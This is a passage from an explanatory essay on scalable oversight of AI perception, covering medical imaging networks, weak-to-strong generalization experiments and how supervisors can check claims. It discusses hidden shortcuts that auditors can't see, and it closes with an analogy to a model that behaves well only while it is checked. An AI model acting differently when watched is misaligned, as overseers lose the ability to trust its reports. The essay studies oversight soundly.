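A single self-check was hardly better than looking at the final answer. On the diagrams, checks by the stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, were almost as good as checks against the true diagram. In a training run on the diagrams, a small model rewarded only for final answers solved 18.8% of problems. Adding the stronger model's check raised this to 21.0%, and adding a check against the true diagram raised it to 22.4%. The gains are small, and the 21.0% comes from a single run. But they suggest that the ease of checking a picture helps only if the training method uses it and the supervisor can see well enough to check.

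### Hard to find and easy to check

Being hard to solve is different from being hard to supervise, though people often treat the two as the same. The Jacobian conjecture is a good example of the difference. It concerns maps that take a few numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole.

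In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this was false. As Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026), he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample. It has three variables and fits on three lines:

$$
F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}
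$$

Checking it takes two steps. First, put in the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. For the second point $xy = -\tfrac32$, so the top line gives

$$
\left(-\tfrac18\right)\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94\left(-\tfrac12\right)\left(-\tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14
$$

and the other two lines give 0. The first point also gives $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Two different inputs lead to the same output, so nobody can undo the map, because the output doesn't reveal which input it came from. Second, work out the Jacobian determinant, a standard combination of the map's derivatives. It comes to −2 everywhere, and since it is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. That is all the conjecture said was impossible.

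The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this an "extremely quick verification" and thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. The determinant is constant only if more than a thousand coefficients cancel out at once, and there are far fewer coefficients to adjust. A computer can also check the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, verifies it with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

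In 2004 a mathematician spent about a hundred hours checking a claimed proof of the two-variable case of the same conjecture and declared it correct. The proof turned out to be wrong, and that case is still open. Although he was an expert, he had to follow a long argument in prose, whereas anyone who can multiply fractions can test a pair of points.

A forecast is the reverse. "This patient will develop pancreatic cancer within three years" takes a few seconds to say, and it may take three years to find out whether it was true. If the system gives a probability, one patient won't settle it even then, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. To estimate how often such forecasts come true, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, a researcher needs about

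$$
n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1^2} \approx 81
$$

patients who received the same forecast, and has to wait for all of them. Treatment makes matters worse. If doctors act on the forecast and the patient stays healthy, the forecast may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked.

A diagnosis is somewhere in between. A pathologist can often confirm it or rule it out with a tissue sample, but taking one from the pancreas carries some risk, and doctors won't biopsy everyone whose scan looks normal just to check the software.

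So claims about images are easier to supervise when they are short, concern something the supervisor can make out, and can be settled just by looking. Many inferences are even easier to supervise if they come with a quick test. The table applies these criteria to the main types of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | There is a kettle on the stove | Anyone with the photograph | Look for it, which takes seconds |
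| Count | There are 14 chairs in the hall | Anyone with the photograph | Mark off each chair; if some are hidden, go to the hall |
| Small detail | The parking meter charges $4 an hour | Anyone with a sharp enough image | Zoom in; if the digits are blurred, visit the meter or find the price list |
| Chart reading | Sales peaked in 2019 at 42 million | Anyone who can read a chart | Read the value off the axis, or look up the data behind the chart for an exact figure |
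| Diagnosis | This scan shows early pancreatic cancer | A radiologist if the signs are visible; otherwise a pathologist, or whoever holds the later records | Examine the scan, test a tissue sample, or wait and follow the patient |
| Forecast | This patient has a 70% chance of developing cancer within three years | Nobody today; later, a researcher with the records of many such patients | Compare the forecasts with what happened, allowing for any treatment |
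| Proof | This map disproves the Jacobian conjecture | Anyone who knows enough algebra, or a proof-checking program | Work through the calculation; a long proof in prose needs experts, who may miss a flaw |

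## How have systems that see more than experts been trained and checked?

Researchers have trained several medical systems to detect things in images that specialists can't, using labels from patients' records instead of specialists' readings of the images. One network distinguishes men from women using a photograph of the retina. Another predicts a patient's race from an X-ray. Mayo Clinic's system finds signs of pancreatic cancer on scans that radiologists had read as normal.

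These systems produce scores, and researchers usually report how good the scores are as an AUC (area under the curve). For a cancer detector, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They didn't know of any way to tell a patient's sex from such a picture. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network at Google to predict risk factors for heart disease and found that it could also predict sex. In the 2018 journal version, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 after training on nearly 1.8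 million images.

The team didn't share the network, so other researchers could only guess which features it used to predict sex. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list some of the guesses, including the geometry of the blood vessels. They trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it got the sex right 82.9% of the time.

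In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues had doctors repeat the experiment without writing code. They gave Google's automated training tool 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, and the resulting network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on later participants in the same study. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

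Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. The network was right about 85.4% of the Moorfields eyes with a healthy fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, but only 69.4% of those with a diseased one. It had learned mainly from healthy volunteers. Even on 714 Biobank photographs too poor for specialists to grade, the network was still right 77.0% of the time.

The sex labels came from a central registry, though some participants had updated them. For one test image, the person's genetic sex differed from the recorded sex. The network predicted the genetic sex, and Korot and colleagues had to count this as an error. That single prediction may have been luck, but it shows that this kind of test measures agreement with a record that can be wrong.

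### Race from X-rays and CT scans

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. Networks trained on each of three large collections of chest X-rays had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. Networks for chest CT scans reached 0.96 on their training collection and 0.87 to 0.90 elsewhere, and one for mammograms reached 0.81.

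Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diseases listed in the patient's file gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Earlier research had found that Black patients have denser bones on average than white patients, so the researchers also clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears. The AUC stayed around 0.95.

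However, a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common across racial groups had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the data may have left too few training images, or disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

The researchers also damaged the images in various ways, mostly using one collection of chest X-rays for which intact images give an AUC of about 0.97.

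| What the network had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Images at 160 × 160 pixels or more | Above 0.95 |
| Images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | Better than chance |
| Images with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred images | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Images with the areas that seemed most important covered up | 0.67 or higher |
| One ninth of the image | Almost the same as the whole image, in most cases |

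In another test, the researchers filtered the X-rays to separate coarse structure from fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and blurs the rest, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and texture. Networks trained on either kind of image could still predict race, and those trained on low-pass images failed only when the blurring was severe. Some of the high-pass images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

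The filter tests show that both the coarse structure and the fine detail of the images carry information about race, so removing only one doesn't eliminate it. They don't show what the original network relied on, because the researchers trained new networks on the filtered images. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate a feature that explained the result.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans that looked normal

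Knowing a patient's sex or race from a scan has little medical use, because doctors can ask, but an early warning of pancreatic cancer could save lives. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee and colleagues, *Gut*, 2026) describes REDMOD, a system from the Mayo Clinic. The program outlines the pancreas on a CT scan, measures the texture of the tissue, and combines 40 of those measurements into a score. About 90% of the 40 measurements come from images that a filter has first separated into coarser and finer detail.

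The researchers collected scans from 219 people who later developed pancreatic cancer. Radiologists had found no cancer on any of the scans, which dated from three months to about three years before diagnosis, according to BMJ Group's April 2026 announcement. For comparison, the researchers used scans from 1,243 people who hadn't developed the disease up to three years later. They trained REDMOD on 156 of the cancer patients and 813 of the others and tested it on the rest.

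In the test, REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the 63 scans from people who later had cancer, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who reviewed the scans flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68.0% and 23.0%, although only 56 of the 219 patients had scans that early. With 63 cases, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A model or radiologist can catch more cancers just by flagging more scans, so REDMOD's advantage would mean less if the radiologists had raised far fewer false alarms.

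REDMOD raised a false alarm on 18.7% of 539 cancer-free scans from several hospitals and on 12.5% of 80 from a public collection. These rates matter because the disease is rare. According to Mayo Clinic's *Early Detection Initiative for Pancreatic Cancer (EDI)*, about 1% of people over 50 with newly developed diabetes are diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years. If doctors scanned 10,000 such people and REDMOD performed as it did in the study, with the higher false-alarm rate, the results would be roughly as follows.

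| | Cancer within three years | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 1,851 | 1,924 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 8,049 | 8,076 |

Only one flagged patient in 26 would have cancer. Among the study's test patients, 13% of whom went on to develop cancer, the same rates would make more than a third of the flags correct. Doctors could reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for a flag, but they would then miss more cancers.

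False-alarm rates can be much lower for a different task. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes PANDA, a system that looks for pancreatic lesions on CT scans made without contrast dye. In a retrospective study of 20,530 patients, it wrongly flagged about one in a thousand of those without the disease. The review found no study of pancreatic imaging showing that using such a system leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

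Mayo Clinic has begun a prospective trial, AI-PACED, which follows patients forward in time. Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* lists it as recruiting, with a start date of March 24, 2026 and 100 participants. Participants must be 50 to 85 years old, have developed diabetes within the past 180 days, and score high on a separate test of cancer risk.

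The trial has three groups, according to the National Cancer Institute's record. One gets CT scans and blood tests at the start, after six months and after a year. Another gets only the blood tests, and for the third the researchers only follow medical records. They follow everyone's records for up to 36 months, so the last results can't arrive before 2029. The researchers will count REDMOD's false positives and the follow-up procedures they lead to.

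The study is too small to show whether REDMOD saves lives. Even if the participants' risk were five times the 1% above, only about five of the 100 would develop cancer, spread across the three groups. Patients also choose their own group, so those who choose scans may differ from those who don't.

### What records can and cannot settle

An AI labeler that can't make out a tumour will reject a true report of one. A later diagnosis avoids this problem because it marks the earlier scan as a cancer case whether or not anyone could see the cancer at the time. Labels for sex and race also don't depend on what anyone can see in the image. Human eyesight therefore didn't limit what these networks could learn, whereas in weak-to-strong training the labels come from a model that is worse at the task than the one being trained.

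Checking predictions against later outcomes can take years. A comparison patient in the REDMOD study counts as healthy only after years without a diagnosis, and even then a tumour may appear later. Archives let researchers avoid the wait, but only if somebody recorded the information they need. Sex is a popular test case partly because nearly every medical dataset includes it. Gichoya and colleagues had to leave out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways. If a vision-language model wrote a full report on a scan, the patient's file might show whether the diagnosis was correct, but not whether the dozen observations that led to it were.

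Checking a score against outcomes also doesn't establish why it works. Mukherjee and colleagues think REDMOD detects early disruption of the tissue's architecture. Their evidence is that filtered texture measurements worked better than unfiltered ones (AUC of 0.82 against 0.74). This shows which measurements helped, but the score could still reflect something that merely tends to accompany cancer.

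Age is one candidate. The researchers matched the two groups by age, but according to BMJ Group, the cancer patients were 69 on average and the others 64. If ages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, age alone would give an AUC of

$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{69-64}{10\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64
$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal probability. That is well short of 0.82, so age can't be the whole story, but the texture of a pancreas may change with age and some of REDMOD's accuracy may come from there. BMJ Group treats it as a sign of reliability that REDMOD gave the same answer on 90 to 92% of scans when researchers compared scans of the same patient taken months apart. A program that had partly learned to recognize an older pancreas would be just as consistent.

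### A shortcut that an auditor can't see

The race result makes this problem more serious because a network trained to find disease could infer a patient's race and use it, and nobody looking at the image would notice.

Suppose a faint shadow on a chest X-ray means disease in 40% of patients, whatever their race. Doctors eventually record 90% of the cases in one racial group, which gets thorough follow-up care, but only half in another, which gets worse care. Among patients with the shadow, they therefore record disease in 36% of the first group and 20% of the second. A network that can tell the groups apart will fit these records best by predicting those two probabilities. If doctors call back everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, they will call back patients from the first group and send home patients from the second with the same shadow and the same actual risk.

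An auditor would have trouble catching this shortcut. The usual first step is to look at which parts of the image most influenced the network, but Gichoya and colleagues found that no region consistently drove the predictions of race. Testing the network at another hospital catches shortcuts that depend on local habits, such as how one hospital marks its films, but it won't catch this one because the information about race is in the patient's own image and works at other hospitals too. Checking the predicted probabilities against the files would make the network look perfect, since it learned the files' bias.

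An auditor would expose the difference by comparing the share of recorded cases that the network catches in each group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits by race, sex and age, and want medical datasets to include race so that auditors can do them. But an audit works only if the auditor thinks of the right attribute and has a record of it, and a network might rely on one that nobody has recorded or even noticed.

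Gichoya and colleagues didn't test whether disease detectors use race in this way. They cite earlier work in which chest X-ray systems wrongly labeled Black and female patients healthy more often than white and male patients, and they suspect a connection. Their own experiments show that the networks could use race, so an audit that finds no problems is less reassuring.

### Teaching people to see what the network sees

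If people could learn to see what these networks detect, they could check some of the claims directly. The retinal studies offer the best evidence on whether people can learn this, because several groups have looked for the differences between men's and women's eyes and two have tried to teach people to spot them.

Some of the differences between men's and women's retinas are measurable. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) cites the team's earlier study of young adults, in which a formula combining known retinal features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas tended to be greener and bluer, with a more oval optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one artery running closer to the fovea.

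They then measured 54 features in 109 Japanese schoolchildren once a year. The AUC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The rise around the start of puberty suggests that the differences are biological and not caused by how the photographs were taken. But no single feature was much use. At the oldest age, only five of the 54 differed significantly between boys and girls, when chance would produce two or three, and the boys and girls overlapped even on those five.

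To find which features to examine, Dieck and colleagues moved a gray square across each photograph and recorded how their network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc usually had a strong effect, so they examined the angles between the blood vessels there. They also tested a theory that the network was detecting a pattern caused by women's second X chromosome. They dropped the theory because the network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome, as female.

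People took an online quiz that explained the vessel angles, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback, and tested them on 50 more. The 210 who finished averaged 54% and the best scored around 70%, with ophthalmologists doing no better than the other participants.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had more success. They trained a network on just 3,306 retinal photographs, then used software to alter pictures in ways that raised the network's confidence that they showed a man's or a woman's eye. The "male" versions had thick tubes that looked like blood vessels. The researchers used such pictures to draw up 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more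 nodes (points where a vessel forks or ends), more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

The second check was worth doing because the differences shrank. Men's eyes had on average 44 more nodes than women's in the first set of photographs but only 17 more in the second, where the typical variation from one eye to another was about 56. Given one man's eye and one woman's eye from the second set, someone who counted the nodes perfectly and picked the eye with more would choose the man's only about 58% of the time.

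Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Training took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after training, everyone tried to pick the man's eye in 100 pairs, each with one man's eye and one woman's.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
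| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

People's scores on these pairs can be compared with a network's AUC, which is also the share of such pairs the network would get right. The network behind the lesson scored 73% on photographs from the same hospital system, so people acquired much of its limited skill. Poplin and colleagues' network would get about 97%, and people's improvement over guessing was only about a third of that network's.

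Pairs are also easier to judge than single photographs. Under the standard model of such judgements, 66% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on photographs shown one at a time. That is still above the 54% average in the online quiz, perhaps because the training covered more features.

The ophthalmologists' years of practice gave them no advantage either. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which seemed to require long experience until researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature. Novices who learned it did as well as professionals. In the retina, however, the network may be combining many small differences, which would be much harder to teach than one clear sign. Ipek Oruc, who led the study, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that there must be more differences to discover.

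The tools for finding which features a network uses are crude. In a 2025 follow-up on people with diabetic eye disease, Delavari and colleagues mapped the regions their network used, which were mainly the center of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but caution that such maps don't show which feature the network uses within a region.

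People who have had this training still couldn't supervise a good network one answer at a time. Suppose a person who is right 61% of the time checks Korot and colleagues' network, which was right on 86.5% of Biobank photographs. If their mistakes are independent, their answers would differ on about 42% of the photographs, and the network would be right in four out of five of those cases.

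## Can a vision model trained on a weaker model's labels outperform it?

When no outside source, such as patients' records, can supply the labels, they have to come from a supervisor who sees less than the model being trained. Researchers can test this by training a strong image model on a weak one's labels, using photographs whose correct labels are already known.

Burns and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 alongside their main experiments on language models. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on true labels to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They had AlexNet label 40,000 photographs, about 40 per category, trained a much stronger model on those labels, and tested it on 10,000 other photographs. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on true labels to estimate how well it could do with a perfect supervisor, a result they call the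 strong ceiling.

The student was DINO, a network that learns from images without labels or captions. Burns and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only a final layer, which converts DINO's internal description of a photograph into one of the 1,000 categories. DINO's pretraining included no category names, whereas the pretraining data for the students in their language experiments probably included similar questions and human answers, which may have made the language task too easy.

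To compare results, they use the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}
$$

AlexNet classified 56.6% of the photographs correctly, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on true labels 74.9%. That gives

$$
\frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%
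$$

The student's 7.6-point lead over its supervisor is too large to be luck on 10,000 test photographs. But the student scored 10.7 points lower when trained on AlexNet's labels than when trained on true labels. A worse student can also have a higher PGR. A less capable version of DINO reached only 60.7%, but it recovered 57.8% of its gap because its ceiling was just 63.7%.

### Later results with images

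Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, repeated the experiment and changed only how the final layer learned. They used a weighted mixture of 100 final layers and reversed the direction in which training measures the difference between the student's probabilities and the supervisor's. The larger student scored above 64.2%, so some of the original shortfall probably came from the training method rather than AlexNet's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also uses AlexNet and DINO, which have since become a common test pair.

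*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a much better supervisor, a network that gets 80.4% on ImageNet. The student, which had also learned from unlabeled images, reached 82.3% when trained on the supervisor's predictions alone, against 83.5% with true labels. The abstract's claim that weak supervision beat training on the full set of true labels comes from runs in which the student got both the true labels and the supervisor's predictions. A supervisor of superhuman perception would have no true labels to add.

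Guo and colleagues adapted their method from distillation, in which the teacher usually labels the same images it was trained on. If they did this too, the labels were probably more accurate than 80.4%, and the test was easier than the one with AlexNet.

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with captions, on labels from small classifiers. The pictures showed 345 kinds of object in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. When the researchers trained a final layer in the ordinary way, CLIP was less accurate than the classifier supervising it in five of the six styles. They got much better results by starting each category from CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, then adjusting that encoding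 to fit the classifiers' labels.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and the smaller DINO | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| AlexNet and the larger DINO | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |
| Stronger supervisor on ImageNet | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 62% |
| Same kind of student on photographs of 8,142 species | 67.4 | 71.6 | 75.3 | 53% |
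| Small classifiers and CLIP, ordinary training | 58.5 | 57.7 | 66.5 | −10% |
| Small classifiers and CLIP, starting from category names | 58.5 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 78% |

The CLIP rows average the six styles. The paper's headline gain of 3.67 points is measured against the best rival training method, which averaged 61.1%, while the gain over the supervisor is 6.3 points. Averaging also obscures how erratic PGR can be for a single style. On photographs, the supervisor scored 85.1%, the student scored 85.4% and the ceiling was 85.3%, so a gain of a third of a point produced a PGR of 129%.

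CLIP's 78% is less impressive than it looks because CLIP had already learned a good deal about what the category names mean. Li and colleagues tried five supervisors on clip art, with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, and the CLIP student's accuracy was always between 71.8% and 72.5%. Raising the supervisor's accuracy by 18 points barely changed the student's, which suggests that the student relied mostly on what it had learned from captions. On quick drawings, which seem to look least like CLIP's training images, the student beat its supervisor by only 1.3 points. DINO is the better test because it needed the supervisor's labels to learn what the categories were.

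### How a student can do better than its labels

Suppose AlexNet labels 40 photographs of huskies. It gets 23 right and labels the other 17 as wolves, malamutes and a dozen other categories. If DINO's pretraining has already grouped the huskies together, the final layer only has to learn a label for that group, and "husky" is by far the most common one. The student can then recognize most huskies, including many that AlexNet gets wrong.

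For this to work, pretraining must have separated the categories before the student is trained on any labels. DINO's ceiling suggests pretraining had separated most of them, since a single layer reached 74.9% with only about 40 correctly labeled examples per category.

Yao, Wang and colleagues tested the role of pretraining directly, though with language models, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). They took 471 snapshots of two models from different points in pretraining, trained a final layer on each using a smaller model's labels, and measured how well it judged which answers were more helpful or harmless. Early snapshots did not outperform the smaller model, but later ones did. A snapshot's success was closely related to how well a simple layer trained on true labels could separate good answers from bad ones in the same snapshot. In one case, this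 separability accounted for about 90% of the variation between snapshots.

The student must also be unable to reproduce all of its supervisor's mistakes. AlexNet's errors depend on the features it uses, and DINO represents images differently, so a simple layer on top of DINO can't match every error. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

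A student can gain from training on a supervisor's labels even when it is no more capable than the supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study simple linear models in which both follow the same rule and have the same capacity. They prove that the student does better when the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues similarly found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels.

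### Measuring the gain by disagreement

If a student improves by leaving out its supervisor's mistakes, the amount by which it disagrees with the labels should indicate how much it has improved. Charikar and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for models that predict numbers. Let $y$ be the true value for an image, $w$ the supervisor's label, $s$ the student's prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all images. Then

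$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w-y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]
$$

The last term, the misfit, is the student's average squared disagreement with the labels after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first, realizability, is that some setting of the student's final layer would give the right answer for every image. The second, convexity, is that averaging any two functions the student could learn gives another function it could learn. The proof also assumes that training finds the function that best fits the labels. It assumes nothing about how good the supervisor is.

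The proof treats each possible way of labeling the images as a point. The student can reach only the points in a convex region (one with no dents), and the truth also lies in that region. The supervisor usually lies outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. At that point, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the formula rearranged.

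Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result to classification, where the misfit measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. An ordinary final layer violates the convexity assumption in this setting, so they use a mixture of 100 such layers. The guarantee still has an error term, which grows with the number of categories and is large for ImageNet's 1,000.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's image experiments, the student with the larger misfit had the lower error and the higher accuracy. But the improvement was smaller than the misfit, and under the formula it should be at least as large. This seems to be mainly because realizability failed, since even students trained on true labels made substantial errors. When they used the best student's answers in place of the truth, the improvement and the misfit matched much more closely.

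A supervisor can calculate the misfit without knowing any true answers, which would be very useful where nobody can check the student's claims. But the supervisor couldn't confirm realizability without true answers. Disagreement with the labels is a good sign only if the student has fitted them as well as it can, because a student that guessed at random would also disagree with them.

### What the student fails to recover

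The formula gives the student's gain but not its remaining error. Suppose the severity of a disease is $y = a + b$, where $a$ is the size of a visible shadow on a scan and $b$ is a faint texture. These are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The student can measure both, but the supervisor can see only the shadow. The supervisor's labels are $w = a + e$, where $e$ is an error with mean 0 and variance 0.5, unrelated to anything the student can measure.

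Given enough labels, the student learns to predict $s = a$. It drops $e$ because it can't predict it, and it ignores $b$ because the texture doesn't help it predict the labels. The squared errors are

$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[b^2\big]}_{\text{student: } 1} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(e-b)^2\big]}_{\text{supervisor: } 1.5} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]}_{\text{misfit: } 0.5}
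$$

The student doesn't use the texture, the only feature visible to it but not to its supervisor. It still succeeds by the usual measures, because it outperforms the supervisor, its gain equals the misfit, and it recovers a third of the gap to a perfect score.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a general result of this kind for final layers trained on fixed features. The student falls short of its ceiling because it copies the supervisor's errors on the part of the right answer that its own main features capture and the supervisor's don't. It doesn't copy errors that its main features can't express, even if it fits the training labels exactly. They built a measure of how much the student's main features capture that the supervisor's don't, which needs no true labels. In tests on molecules and language, this measure predicted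 which students would do better, but they didn't test it on images.

The husky and texture examples differ in what the supervisor's labels contain. AlexNet recognizes some huskies, and the student extends the label to other huskies that it perceives as similar. In the texture example, no label reflects the texture, so the student has no correct labels to extend.

A student can also learn consistent mistakes in its labels. If AlexNet labels every husky in snow a wolf, and DINO represents snow clearly, the student can easily learn to do the same. In a language task, Burns and colleagues gave students labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly better when the errors came from a model whose features they shared. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which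 made copying trivial, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

They warn that this could be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because human mistakes may be easy for models trained on human data to predict. It may be easier for a medical system to learn what a radiologist would say about a scan than to learn the state of the patient's pancreas.

One remedy is to reward the student for confident answers even when they contradict the supervisor, which helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. On language tasks, this raised Burns and colleagues' median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It has done much less for images. In Guo and colleagues' ImageNet test, it raised accuracy from 82.32% to 82.38%. Their own version, which adjusts the balance between the supervisor's labels and the student's answers for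 each image, reached 82.51%. When Li and colleagues used the original version to train CLIP's final layer, average accuracy fell to 54.0%, below the supervisor's.

### Supervisors that make different mistakes

A supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's should be more useful than one that shares them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. The paper's similarity measure counts only agreement beyond chance, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions. It also distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes the models' probabilities into account.

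The more similar the supervisor and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the models. After controlling for those differences, it was −0.35, which is unlikely to be chance but accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody has a good way to make two models less similar without changing their abilities.

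Goel and colleagues also looked at which questions the students got right. When the supervisor was wrong but the same student trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Pretraining would explain this improvement. When the supervisor was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. It had apparently learned some things from its supervisor that true labels hadn't taught it, though some of these answers may be luck, since two training runs rarely fail on exactly the same questions. The "ceiling" in PGR is therefore not a strict limit.

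Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If image models follow the same trend, a slightly older model may be a worse supervisor for a new one than AlexNet was for DINO. The older model would be far more accurate than AlexNet, but its mistakes would be easier for the new model to copy.

### Better eyesight, but human categories

These experiments are closer to supervising superhuman perception than RLAIF-V is, because the student sees better than its supervisor. AlexNet also supplied the labels itself, including thousands of wrong ones, instead of choosing among the student's answers, and DINO still improved on those labels.

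But people invented ImageNet's categories and can recognize them, and AlexNet learned them from true labels. Although 43% of AlexNet's labels were wrong, it had been trained to predict the right categories. Burns and colleagues also needed true labels to measure the student's accuracy and to find how accurate it could have been if trained on them. Without true labels, they would have known that DINO disagreed with AlexNet, but not which of the two was right.

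Mayo Clinic's pancreatic scans show what can happen without such labels. If researchers had used the radiologists' original readings as labels, the cancer patients' scans would have had the same label as everyone else's, and training would not have taught a student model to tell them apart, even if it represented them differently. The radiologists' later review caught some of the cancers, which would give a student some labeled examples to learn from. Its ability to find the rest would depend on whether those scans resembled the flagged ones in its own representation.

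## Does training on claims supervisors can check carry over to claims they cannot?

If nobody can label the scans that matter most, developers can train a model on cases that somebody can label and hope that its accuracy carries over to the rest. A shop owner does something similar when she counts a new cashier's till every night for a month, finds it right each time, and stops counting. The cashier may be honest, or he may have learned to be careful only while she was counting.

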